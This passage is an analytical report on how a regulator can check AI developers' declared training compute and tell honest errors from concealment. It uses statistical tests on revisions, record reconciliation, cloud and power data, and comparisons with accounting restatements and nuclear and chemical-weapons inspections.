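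The company also shouldn't decide which errors matter. Munter's *Assessing Materiality* (2022), a statement he made as the SEC's acting chief accountant, focuses on how a reasonable investor would see an error. According to Moss Adams' *SEC Statement on Assessing Materiality* (2022), an accounting firm's summary, the assessment should exclude any bias of the company, its auditor and its audit committee, and a numerically large error is hard to dismiss as immaterial on the basis of its circumstances. The same applies to compute. Suppose a developer declares 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 4 × 10^25. Both figures are above the threshold, so the error doesn't seem to affect the model's classification. But if the developer argues that its model is an exception, the Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold when it judges whether the model is among the most advanced,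 and the false figure would help the developer.

Providers report compute in a notification to two significant figures, so 1.0 × 10^25 can stand for anything from about 9.95 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. When the reported figure is near the threshold, the reviewer should use the unrounded worksheet to determine which side the model falls on.

Materiality determines only whether an error needs correcting, not whether the developer is to blame for it. A developer in version A or B whose figure lands near 10^25 has to give the right one promptly, but it may have done nothing dishonest. This answers the possible objection that treating every slip near the threshold as serious punishes developers for the size of their model.

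### Keeping hindsight out

An omission looks obvious to someone who already knows what is missing. A reviewer who reads the July letter first will find signs of reinforcement learning throughout the March documents, including in passing remarks that no one in March would have taken for a plan.

The IASB faced the same objection when it required companies to restate old accounts. It answered that correcting an error is not an unfair use of hindsight, because the definition of an error covers only information available at the time. The New Zealand standard-setter XRB reprints this explanation. In an example from IAS 8, a company that miscalculated what it owed employees for sick leave must correct the old figure, but it must ignore an unusually severe flu season that came after it approved the accounts.

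To apply this to compute, the reviewer can use the date the developer approved the declaration as the cutoff, not the date the training run ended. In the invented case the cutoff is 10 June, so a log summary that reached the company on 5 June counts even though pre-training had finished in May. The reviewer then lists only the information that existed by that date, and marks which items the developer had on file and which it could have obtained with reasonable effort. Without the second group, a developer could protect itself by never asking for its cloud bills. That group should include only things that the rules or ordinary practice would have led a developer to check, such as the chip reservations for each phase.

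A document written after the date can still be relevant. If an engineer exports the April chip logs in July, the export belongs on the list because the information in it was available in April. If the company discovers in July that its monitoring software had been overstating chip speed all spring, the corrected speed is a new estimate because nobody could reasonably have known about the fault earlier. The exception is if staff had ignored warnings about the software.

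The reviewer can also give the dated file to a colleague who hasn't seen the revised figure and ask for a total. If the colleague gets about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the first declaration was probably a fair reading of what the developer had. A total close to 1.07 × 10^25 suggests the developer made an avoidable mistake. It's better to ask two or three colleagues, because one careful reader may spot something that most competent people would miss.

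Sometimes the documents have no reliable dates, or the developer has deleted them. Under IAS 8, a company that can't separate what it knew then from what it learned later corrects its figures from the earliest date it can and explains why it can't go back further. A reviewer in this position should classify the revision as undetermined and ask the developer to explain the gap in its files. Treating the revision as a new estimate by default would reward a developer for losing its March plan.

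## Look at the size, direction and timing of revisions

When a developer's files don't show why one figure was wrong, its other figures may help. Over many figures, unrelated honest errors should fall on both sides of the true value, so a long run of errors that all favor the developer needs an explanation.

Suppose the invented developer has declared the training compute of eight models and later corrected every figure. It originally declared 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Model 8.

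| Model | Correction | Cause | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | Assumed utilisation too low | 5 months |
| 2 | +9% | Same assumption | 4 months |
| 3 | +11% | Same assumption | 7 months |
| 4 | +8% | Same assumption | 3 months |
| 5 | −3% | Row counted twice | 6 days |
| 6 | +14% | Cluster missing | 5 months |
| 7 | +5% | Token count from an old plan | 4 months |
| 8 | +34% | Synthetic data and reinforcement learning missing | 3 weeks |

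An upward correction means the developer first understated its compute, which helps it under the EU AI Act. By that standard, seven of the eight errors favoured the developer.

### The sign test

The sign test uses only the direction of each error, not its size. If each error is equally likely to help or hurt the developer, eight errors have 2^8 = 256 equally likely sequences. One sequence has eight favourable errors and eight have exactly seven, so the chance of seven or more is 9/256, or 3.5%. Statisticians often treat a probability below 5% as worth explaining. The test can't reach that level with fewer than five errors, because even four favourable errors out of four would occur by chance 6.25% of the time.

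The reviewer has to decide which direction counts as favourable before looking at the errors, because a developer may also want to overstate its compute to impress investors. A reviewer who would have been suspicious of seven errors in either direction should double the 3.5% to 7%.

Testing many developers also produces false alarms. If 30 honest developers each make eight independent errors, on average about one of them will have seven or more errors in its favour. The chance that at least one does is 66%.

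### Shared causes and one-sided checking

The 3.5% also holds only if the errors are independent, and those in the table are not. Four of the errors come from the same assumption about utilisation, so there are only five separate causes, of which four were favourable. The chance of four or more out of five being favourable is 6/32, or 19%, which is unremarkable. If one biased spreadsheet had produced all eight figures, all eight errors would have fallen on the same side, with a 50% chance of that side being the favourable one.

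A shared cause is a good excuse only until the developer learns about it. If the developer had already corrected model 1 when it declared model 4, it knew its utilisation assumption was too low but used it again.

The test also fails when checks find some kinds of error more often than others. The AI Office has more reason to examine a model declared just below 10^25 FLOP than one declared just above, so it will mostly find understatements. Suppose its checks uncover understatements four times as often as overstatements. Then, even if developers make equal numbers of each, 80% of the errors it finds will favour the developer, and a set of eight errors will include seven or more favourable ones about half the time.

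The developer can cause the same distortion. If its engineers recheck every estimate above the threshold but accept every estimate below it, they will remove the overstatements and leave the understatements, without anyone entering a false number. This is poor practice and possibly negligent, but it is different from hiding a known total. The reviewer can look for it by asking which figures the developer rechecked and why. The reviewer can avoid one-sided checking by recalculating a random sample of the developer's figures.

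### OpenAI's changing test scores

A recent example, involving test scores rather than compute or safety spending, shows how hard it can be to judge the direction of a set of changes. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced its model GPT-6 Astra in a blog post that gave test scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and rival models from Anthropic. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed within hours.

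| Score | First figure | Changed to | Reversed by the next evening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | Under review |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | Partly, to 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | Yes |
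| Astra, coding | 57.7% | 57.9% | No |
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 (reasoning) | 98.6%, in a draft for the press | 99.99% | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | Not reported |

Six of the nine changes were favourable if "favourable" means that OpenAI's models look better against Anthropic's, and five were if it means that Astra looks better against every other model, including its own predecessor. If the changes were honest and independent, at least six of nine would be favourable 25% of the time, and at least five 50% of the time. The changes were also not independent, since the two hallucination rates moved together, and Forlini picked out the notable changes. The sign test therefore gives no good reason to suspect a bias.

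OpenAI told Forlini that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. It was considering restoring Sol's earlier, lower ExploitBench score because the higher one came from a reasoning setting that customers can't buy. Variation of a few points fits the small changes well, but is a less convincing explanation for the drop of almost ten points in Fable 5.1's mathematics score.

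OpenAI also gave changing reasons for withdrawing the post shortly after it first appeared. It first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that the scores were not involved.

Outside researchers disagreed about how suspicious this was. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better scores. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI found late changes unsurprising, because the test setup often shifts in the last days before a launch. He wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. The same rule would help with compute figures. A reviewer should also save dated copies of published figures, as the Internet Archive did here.

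### Size, timing and repeated corrections

The signed-rank test takes the size of each error into account, whereas the sign test gives a 1% error the same weight as a 30% error. The reviewer ranks the errors from smallest to largest, ignoring direction, and adds up the ranks of the unfavourable ones. In the table of eight models, the only unfavourable error is also the smallest, so the sum is 1. If each error were equally likely to go either way, a sum of 1 or less would occur in 2 of the 256 possible sequences of directions, or 0.8% of the time. If the unfavourable error had been the largest, the sum would have been 8, and a sum of 8 or less would occur 9.8% of the time. This test also assumes independent errors, so the repeated utilisation mistake weakens it too.

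The developer in the table corrected its one unfavourable error in six days and took between three weeks and seven months to correct the others. This is weak evidence, because the unfavourable error would be the quickest to correct one time in eight if the order were random. A row counted twice may also be easier to spot than a missing cluster. The gap would mean more if the developer had discovered all the errors equally quickly and delayed only the upward corrections.

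Repeated corrections to the same figure offer another check. An honest best estimate already reflects everything the developer knows, so nobody should be able to predict whether the next revision will raise or lower it. Suppose a developer declares 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP and then raises the figure to 8.8, 9.6 and 10.7 × 10^24, each time after a question from the AI Office. By the third revision, an outsider could guess that the next one would also be upward, and the developer should have been able to as well. Revisions should also get smaller as better records replace assumptions, but here they grow from 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

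A correction made after a regulator's question can still be honest, because people check more carefully when asked. The reviewer should check whether the developer corrected only the item in question or also looked for similar mistakes.

Syria repeatedly corrected its chemical weapons declaration over a much longer period. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and had to declare its whole programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects countries under the treaty. By January 2022, Syria had amended its first declaration 17 times, according to Global Issues' *UN disarmament chief urges Syria to come clean on chemical weapons* (2022). Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025) reports 20 amendments under Bashar al-Assad, whose government fell in December 2024, and says they never met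 the OPCW's standards.

The number of amendments alone didn't prove deceit. Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics, says some omissions may have been unintentional, and a country at war can lose records and access to its own sites. Syria's answers were stronger evidence. In 2016 the OPCW's director-general complained that many of them were "not scientifically or technically plausible". According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had also resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the inspectors had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme.

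In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in Syria. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the OPCW has concluded that Syria "attempted — unsuccessfully — to mislead the international community" about the size of its programme. At the UN Security Council's *9930th meeting* (2025), Russia's representative had argued that armed groups and air strikes had disrupted the sites too much for new samples and documents to be reliable. UN News' *Syria* reports that, after the discoveries, Russia also objected to how quickly the OPCW appeared to assign blame.

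The new government then amended the declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. Inspectors confirmed that the weapons matched the revised declaration and verified the destruction of 42 bombs. A reviewer who only counted amendments would hold this one against Syria along with the earlier 20, although the new government had opened the sites and handed over documents. It had its own reasons to cooperate, including sanctions relief, but the inspectors could check what it declared. New managers at an AI developer who correct their predecessors' compute figures would be in a similar position.

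### Figures just below a threshold

Declared figures from different developers can also cluster just below a threshold. Suppose 15 models have declared figures within 10% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, with 12 below it and three above. If the threshold had no influence, about half should fall on each side in such a narrow range, and the chance of 12 or more falling below it would be 1.8%.

Such a cluster would show that the threshold affects what developers do or what they declare, but not which. A developer may lawfully plan a smaller run, for example by training on fewer tokens, to avoid the duties that apply above 10^25 FLOP. It may also lawfully publish its synthetic data and leave the compute used to generate that data out of the count. If several developers made these choices, their figures would cluster without any of them misstating anything.

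Recalculating compute from the logs can separate these explanations. A developer that planned a smaller run used fewer GPU-hours, and its training plan should include the limit. If it declared 9.7 × 10^24 and the reviewer gets about the same figure, the run was below the threshold. If the recalculated totals for most of the cluster are around 1.08 × 10^25, the developers have understated their compute, though they may all have misread the same rule. The reviewer should also recalculate the figures just above the threshold for comparison. Outside estimates made without access to records are usually too imprecise to help, and the 30% margin for compute estimates covers the entire cluster.

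The reviewer also has to consider how the 15 figures were collected. If the AI Office requests figures mainly from developers it suspects of being close to the threshold, that selection will create part of the cluster.

### Small differences that add up

A developer could also hide compute in amounts too small to notice individually. Nuclear inspectors face this problem when a plant might lose a little uranium or plutonium each month. In each accounting period, they compare the stock that should be there according to the books with the stock that the plant measures. The difference is called material unaccounted for (MUF):

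MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

MUF is rarely zero, because no measurement is exact and some material stays in the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with its standard deviation, the typical size of the differences that measurement error alone would cause. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that the aim is to detect a shift in the whole series of values, which is difficult when the shift is small compared with the standard deviation.

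Suppose measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 kg a month and someone removes 0.5 kg a month. If the inspector sets the alarm to go off in 5% of months without a loss, the alarm has about a 13% chance of catching the theft in any one month. After a year the total loss is 6 kg. Independent measurement errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the yearly total is 1 kg times the square root of 12, or about 3.5 kg. A test on that total with the same false alarm rate has a 53% chance of detecting the loss. After two years the chance is 79%.

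In practice, the monthly errors aren't independent, because one month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. Burr and Hamada's *Smoothing and Time Series Modeling of Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (2014) adjusts the data for such links, then applies a cumulative-sum test, which keeps a running total of the deviations.

A reviewer could do the same with GPU-hours. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. Each month it reports how many it used for training, other research and customers, and how many were idle, but the total is 156,000 GPU-hours short. If errors in the monthly records have a standard deviation of 2%, or 144,000 GPU-hours, a single month's gap is unremarkable. Over a year, the gap reaches 1.87 million GPU-hours against a standard deviation of about 0.5 million, which is very unlikely to be random error. At the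 chip speed and utilisation assumed earlier, the chips could perform 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the missing hours, as much as the invented developer left out of its first declaration.

A constant fault would produce the same result. If the monitoring software misses 2% of all work, the gap will grow every month even though nobody is hiding anything. The reviewer should test the software before drawing conclusions from the total. Computation is also harder to check than plutonium, because an inspector can weigh a plutonium store again but can only check the records of past GPU-hours.

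Those records may be false. A plant operator that removes material can raise the figure for its closing stock by the same amount, so MUF stays near zero. Inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves and calculate D, the difference between the operator's measurements and their own. Subtracting D from MUF gives the balance according to the inspectors' measurements. A manual from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) includes separate tests for MUF, D and MUF − D. *International safeguards for a MOX facility*, a report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, applies the MUF − D test to a series of balances to detect falsification spread over a long period. For compute, a cloud provider's usage logs could take the place of the inspectors' measurements.

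### Lessons from company restatements

To interpret a suspicious pattern, a reviewer also needs to know how often honest and dishonest developers each produce it. Nobody has such data for AI developers. Accounting researchers have related data from the thousands of companies that have restated their accounts, but they first had to separate honest errors from deliberate misstatements, which they call irregularities.

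In *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research*, Leone, Hennes and Miller (2008) classed a restatement as an irregularity if the company described it as fraud or an irregularity, if US authorities investigated it, or if there was another independent investigation. They treated the rest as errors.

Hennes and her colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 14% when a company announced an irregularity and 2% when it announced an error. Fraud-related class actions followed most of the irregularities but only one of the errors. Audit Analytics' *Long-Term Capital Market Consequences of Financial Restatements* notes that irregularities were also associated with more departures of senior executives. A study that combined errors with irregularities would therefore understate how often executives lose their jobs after a deliberate misstatement.

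These results support the classification but aren't fully independent of it. Investors and lawyers react to words such as "fraud" and to news of an investigation, the same signs the researchers used. The method also classifies unsuspected fraud as error. The AI Office can't use it to decide whether to investigate, since a case would count as an irregularity partly because someone had investigated it.

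*Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* later tested the databases that such studies rely on and found that they omit most of the relevant announcements, and that most of the events they do include are unrelated to financial fraud. The date they give for a case is also often months after the first news of it, so a study that uses that date can miss the first fall in the share price. Any similar database for AI developers should record when each problem first became known and include cases in which an investigation found an honest mistake.

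### From a pattern to a probability

The 3.5% from the sign test is the chance that a developer making independent honest errors would produce the pattern, not the chance that the developer is honest. To estimate the chance of honesty, the reviewer also needs the prior, which is the probability of concealment before seeing the pattern, and the chance of the pattern if the developer is concealing something.

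Suppose the prior probability of concealment is 10%, and that the pattern appears in 60% of concealment cases and 15% of honest ones. The 60% allows for developers that falsify only one figure or add small unfavourable errors as cover. The 15% is higher than 3.5% because some honest errors share a cause. If a quarter of honest developers use a single method that is equally likely to err either way, half of those will show the pattern, as will 3.5% of the rest, which is about 15% in total.

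Out of 1,000 cases, 100 then involve concealment, and 60 of these show the pattern. Of the 900 honest cases, 135 show it. The probability of concealment, given the pattern, is

60 ÷ (60 + 135) = 31%

The pattern triples the probability of concealment, but among cases that show it, honest ones still outnumber concealment by more than two to one. It therefore justifies asking for records but is weak grounds for an accusation. If the pattern is missing, the probability of concealment falls from 10% to about 5%, since 40 concealment cases and 765 honest ones don't show it.

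Suppose the reviewer then finds a document that is 20 times more likely to exist if the developer was concealing compute than if it was honest. The odds of concealment were 60 to 135. Multiplying the first number by 20 makes them 1,200 to 135, a probability of 90%.

All of these inputs are invented, and the prior is especially hard to justify. The reviewer should repeat the calculation with other values:

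| Prior | After the pattern | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 62% |
| 10% | 31% | 90% |
| 30% | 63% | 97% |

With a prior of 2%, even the document leaves considerable doubt. The calculation works only if each piece of evidence adds new information. If an engineer's email and a manager's reply both describe the same missing cluster, the reviewer can't multiply the odds by 20 twice. The reviewer also can't count the document separately from the pattern if it only lists the revisions that make up the pattern.

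## Check the figure against records and audits

A suspicious pattern of revisions gives a reviewer good reason to ask for the developer's records, but some records are much stronger evidence than others. If the manager who declared a compute figure also wrote the spreadsheet behind it, the two will match whether or not the figure is right. An invoice from the cloud provider is a better test, because the manager had no part in preparing it.

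### Which records to rely on

The table starts with the records that would be hardest for that manager to alter and ends with those the manager may have written.

| Record | Who produces it | Evidence of the true amount | Evidence of what the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity meter readings | Utility | Good for energy, rough for GPU-hours | Little |
| Cloud invoices and usage data | Cloud provider | Good for GPU-hours, poor for what the chips were doing | Some, since the company received the total on a known date |
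| Chip purchases | Chip maker or dealer | Upper limit only | Some, since the company knew its capacity |
| Job-scheduler logs | Software on the cluster | The most detailed, if complete | Some, since staff could look up the total |
| General ledger | Finance department | Cost only | Some, since it records how the company classified the spending |
| Compute allocation budgets | Senior managers | Weak, since plans change | Strong for what managers expected |
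| Drafts and messages | The people who prepared the figure | Weak | Strongest |

To distinguish a mistake from concealment, a reviewer needs records that show how much compute was used and records that show what the manager knew. The utility's meter readings are good evidence of the amount because a manager can't change them, but they are poor evidence of what the manager knew because the manager has probably never seen them. A chat message about leaving out a cluster is good evidence of what the manager knew, though it may be vague about GPU-hours.

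In one version of the invented case, the developer used 7.43 million GPU-hours, but its spreadsheet left out a cluster and listed only 5.56 million. An invoice for the full 7.43 million would establish the shortfall and show that someone in the company had the right total, though perhaps only a clerk in accounts payable. To find out whether the manager who approved the declaration knew, the reviewer needs evidence tied to that manager, such as an email forwarding them the invoice or an access log for the cluster's usage page.

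The author of a message matters as much as its content. If a manager writes "Leave out the second cluster", that is strong evidence against the manager, because people seldom invent evidence against themselves. A message from the same manager saying "We have included everything" is only weak evidence in their favour, since a dishonest manager could write it too.

An independent record, such as a cloud invoice, is less reliable when the developer supplies the copy, because someone could have edited it. Auditors deal with this by asking the supplier to reply to them directly, which they call an external confirmation. Two records can also share a source. Finance staff copy the amounts on cloud invoices into the general ledger, the company's main book of accounts, so a match between the two adds little evidence that the amounts are correct.

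Job-scheduler logs need the most care. The scheduler is the program that assigns chips to jobs, and it normally records when each job started and stopped, how many chips it used and who submitted it. An administrator could delete entries, but the logged total would fall short of the invoice or the meter. Giving a job a misleading name is much easier and leaves every total unchanged.

For safety spending, the scheduler logs are the best record of the compute actually used, if each job is labelled with a team name. The ledger covers salaries and outside contracts, but it helps only if the company had a separate account for safety when it spent the money. If finance staff created that account after the chief executive announced a figure, they had to decide which past spending belonged in it. The reviewer should ask for a list of the entries they moved.

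These checks are possible only if the records still exist. Detailed logs take up storage, so a company may routinely delete them after a few months. The reviewer should first ask the developer and its cloud provider to stop deleting them.

### What staff can add

Training a large model takes hundreds of people, and some of them will know if a declaration is false. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors named in developers' own papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Their study, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not been formally peer reviewed, is about how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, but much of it also applies to a regulator checking a company.

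Baker and colleagues list the staff who would probably know about a false declaration, including the engineers who did the work, the managers who ordered or coordinated the deception, and anyone who had to defeat a technical check. If a company secretly used a known cluster, the cluster's operators might notice too.

Most employees would not recognise a false total, because an engineer knows how many chips one job used but may never see the figure the company sent to the AI Office. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest showing employees the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, on a supervised computer in an office the inspectors control. Every relevant employee would visit for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. A regulator could start with something simpler, such as asking ten engineers separately which clusters they used and comparing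 their answers with the declaration.

Erben and colleagues point out that the EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Baker and colleagues also consider rewarding whistleblowers financially, as the SEC does with 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. They suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report, because rewards could encourage false accusations.

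Anonymous accounts in the press are much harder to use. A reader can't tell how close the source was to the decision, whether they have a grievance, or whether three sources are repeating what one colleague told them. The source may also know only one team's share of the compute, as with the former OpenAI employees. A regulator that knows a source's name and keeps it confidential can ask follow-up questions and check where the person worked.

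An anonymous report is most useful when it leads to a record. The reviewer can check "the spreadsheet leaves out the Ohio cluster" against an invoice within a day, but can do little with "management lied about compute". The absence of reports is weak evidence that a company is honest. Baker and colleagues accept that a company could restrict the truth to a few loyal people, and the memo in version C of the invented case needed only one manager and a handful of staff. Baker and colleagues also expect that automation could reduce the number of people involved in AI development, which would leave fewer possible witnesses.

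### Account for every GPU-hour

In a reconciliation, the reviewer starts with all the compute a cluster could have supplied and subtracts each known use. For example, if a developer has a cluster of 50,000 chips and the reviewer examines 90 days, the starting total is 4.5 million chip-days.

| Item | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (50,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days) | 108 |
| Serving customers | −40 |
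| Declared training | −30 |
| Research | −25 |
| Idle and failed time | −8 |
| **Unexplained** | **5** |

The unexplained time is less than 5% of the total, but it could hold a lot of training. At 40% utilisation of chips with a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s, it comes to

5 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 = 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP on its own, but adding it to a model that the developer declared at 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP would bring the total over the threshold, to about 1.5 × 10^25.

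There are many innocent ways to lose 5 million GPU-hours, and most of them leave a trace somewhere.

| Innocent explanation | Record that would test it | Possible size |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips entered service late | Delivery notes and installation records | 5 million, if 5,000 chips were 42 days late |
| Chips were away for repair | Maintenance tickets and returns to the manufacturer | 2.2 million, if 2% were always missing |
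| The serving report covers only 85 days | Start and end dates of each report | About 2.4 million |
| Jobs reserved whole servers but used only some of the chips | Reservations compared with chip activity | Depends on the mix of jobs |
| Staff tested hardware outside the scheduler | Administrators' logs | Usually small |
| The company lent capacity to a partner | Contract, and the partner's own records | Any |
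| Monitoring software failed for some days | Gaps in the logs, compared with the electricity meter | Any |

The reviewer should break down the missing hours by week and by server before accepting any of these explanations. If late delivery is the cause, the gap should fall in the first six weeks and in the servers that arrived late. A hidden training run would probably show a different pattern. For example, 10,000 connected chips running almost continuously for three weeks could account for the whole gap.

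Several explanations may each cover part of the gap. Suppose late chips account for 3 million GPU-hours and repairs for 1.5 million, leaving 0.5 million unexplained. Those hours could have supplied 7 × 10^23 FLOP. That is too little to bring a model declared at 5 × 10^24 FLOP up to the 10^25 threshold, but it could put a model declared at 9.5 × 10^24 over it, so the reviewer of that model would still have to account for those hours.

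Even if the hours in the accounts add up to the total, some may be mislabelled. At 40% utilisation, the 25 million hours of "research" in the table could supply 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the EU threshold. A developer hiding a training run would do better to label it research than to leave its hours unaccounted for. The reviewer should therefore find out what the largest jobs under each label produced. If an experiment was real, there are usually notes, test results and people who remember it.

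The reviewer can check the hours declared for serving customers against sales. Serving needs only the forward pass, so a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. If its chips run at 10% utilisation while serving, 40 million GPU-hours would process about 71 trillion tokens. If the company's bills to customers and its records of free use add up to only 20 trillion, it needs to explain the difference. The 10% is a guess, though, and utilisation can be much lower, so only a large difference is informative.

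A reconciliation also covers only the clusters on the reviewer's list. To look for others, the reviewer can search the ledger for payments to any cloud company, chip dealer or data-centre landlord. Payments to other AI developers matter too, because if a developer buys synthetic data from another company's model, the work of generating it never appears on the developer's own cluster. Casper and colleagues note that the amount of compute may then be unknown, while the cost is clear and auditable. This is another reason for the separate cost and compute thresholds they propose.

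### What a cloud provider can show

Cloud providers could supply much of the data needed to check a declared figure. According to Erben and colleagues, they already collect a wide range of usage data for billing and performance monitoring. A regulator could use the number of chips a customer has, the network between them and the length of use to judge whether a large training run was likely. It could then estimate the compute by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the time and an assumed utilisation. Data traffic within the cluster would allow a more precise estimate.

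Both estimates give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. For the cluster above, 108 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation come to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but much of that time went to serving customers and research. The provider's data would show how much compute the developer could have used, but not what for. A developer could also split its training among several providers, so that no single provider had records of all of it.

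Erben and colleagues consider the technical side feasible but the legal side hard. They cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the AI Office would have to get help from other governments or enforce EU law abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to prove compliance. This would be little burden for an honest developer, but a dishonest one could avoid the check by not asking.

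The data is also weaker evidence when the cloud provider and the developer are closely connected. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so a bill from the cloud division to the AI division would be an internal document. Microsoft and OpenAI keep separate accounts, but Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. An invoice between them is stronger evidence than an internal bill but weaker than an invoice from a provider with no stake in the developer.

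When the developer and its cloud provider are the same firm, the reviewer has to look for records outside it, from the electricity utility, the chip suppliers and the contractors who installed the servers. Internal bills still have some value if the cloud division produced them every month, before anyone prepared the declaration. Billing staff who don't know about the 10^25 threshold have no reason to adjust their figures to it. But the executives above both divisions could order either one to change its records.

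### Checks that are still proposals

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance that they think could eventually work largely independently of one another. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. The other three use features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power draw. The table combines their assessment with that of Erben and colleagues.

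| Check | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the developer's own estimates | Usable now | Cannot detect consistent fraud |
| Financial audits | Usable now | Forged documents |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | A small, loyal group can keep a secret |
| Cloud-provider data | Technically feasible, legally difficult | Upper limit only, and weaker if the firms are connected |
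| Power sensors | Simple meters exist, but the analysis is unfinished | Power is a rough guide to operations |
| Devices on the network between chips | In need of development | The best versions require new hardware |
| Logging inside the chip | In need of development | Chip security is not good enough yet |

Baker and colleagues treat financial audits as only a supplement to other checks. They add that forging the audited documents would be harder at a company whose employees could report it.

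A power meter can't simply be read as a FLOP counter, because a chip's utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90%, and the energy it needs for each operation depends on the number format, memory traffic and temperature. There are three proposed ways around this. An inspector could calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have needed, estimate total operations from the power draw, or compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work.

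The chip-hour calculation uses the hardware formula in reverse:

hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × achievable utilisation)

Suppose the developer in the reconciliation says that its 30 million hours of declared training produced 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies 34% utilisation. If a competent team could have reached 40%, the work needed only 25.3 million hours. The developer could have used the other 4.7 million for a second run, even though its table assigns them all to training. Mediocre engineering could equally explain them. Baker and colleagues recognise that honest companies could fail this test, and suggest that inspectors could help them reach the expected efficiency.

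Another proposal is to check that a declared run took place. The developer hands over its data, code and saved intermediate versions of the model, and inspectors repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trust. If the results roughly match, the declared run becomes more credible. Researchers have found ways to fake such evidence, so Baker and colleagues say the method needs further tests to catch fakes.

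Baker and colleagues expect measurements from outside the chip to leave significant margins of error even at their best, so they would suit an agreement that only has to detect large violations. Power sensors would probably miss the 7% understatement that would bring the invented model below the EU threshold.

### Two nuclear declarations

Nuclear inspectors have long compared declarations with physical evidence and old records, and two cases from 1992 show how differently a discrepancy can develop.

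In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, stating that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process. If both came from one campaign, they should have matched each other and the declared history of the fuel in the reactor, but they did not, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

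The agency asked for operating records and for access to two sites that it believed held nuclear waste. In September 1992 its officials had seen the visible part of a building at one of the sites, and they later learned that the building also had a floor below ground. North Korea refused to let them return, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance.

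That finding rested on the refusal of access, and the agency never established how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. Its officials had warned only that they couldn't rule out additional "grams or kilograms". North Korea (DPRK, 1995) called the inconsistencies "a deliberate fabrication" by the agency's staff. About ten years after the original dispute, inspectors still couldn't verify the 1992 declaration, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General*.

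In 1992 IAEA inspectors also found an apparent discrepancy at each of South Africa's two enrichment plants when they calculated how much uranium-235, the type needed for weapons, should have passed through them. The operator had a plausible explanation. It had measured its valuable enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for checking measurements of depleted uranium, because this by-product was worth little. Depleted uranium made up a large part of the balance, so small errors in measuring it could produce a large discrepancy.

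The inspectors then tested the explanation by comparing accounting records with operating logs, transfers between plants and electricity consumption, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). They checked records at random and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. They also analysed many samples and visited every location they asked to see. They set aside the operator's own yearly figures for missing material as too uncertain. After examining many thousands of records, the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the pilot plant's output was consistent with the uranium it had received.

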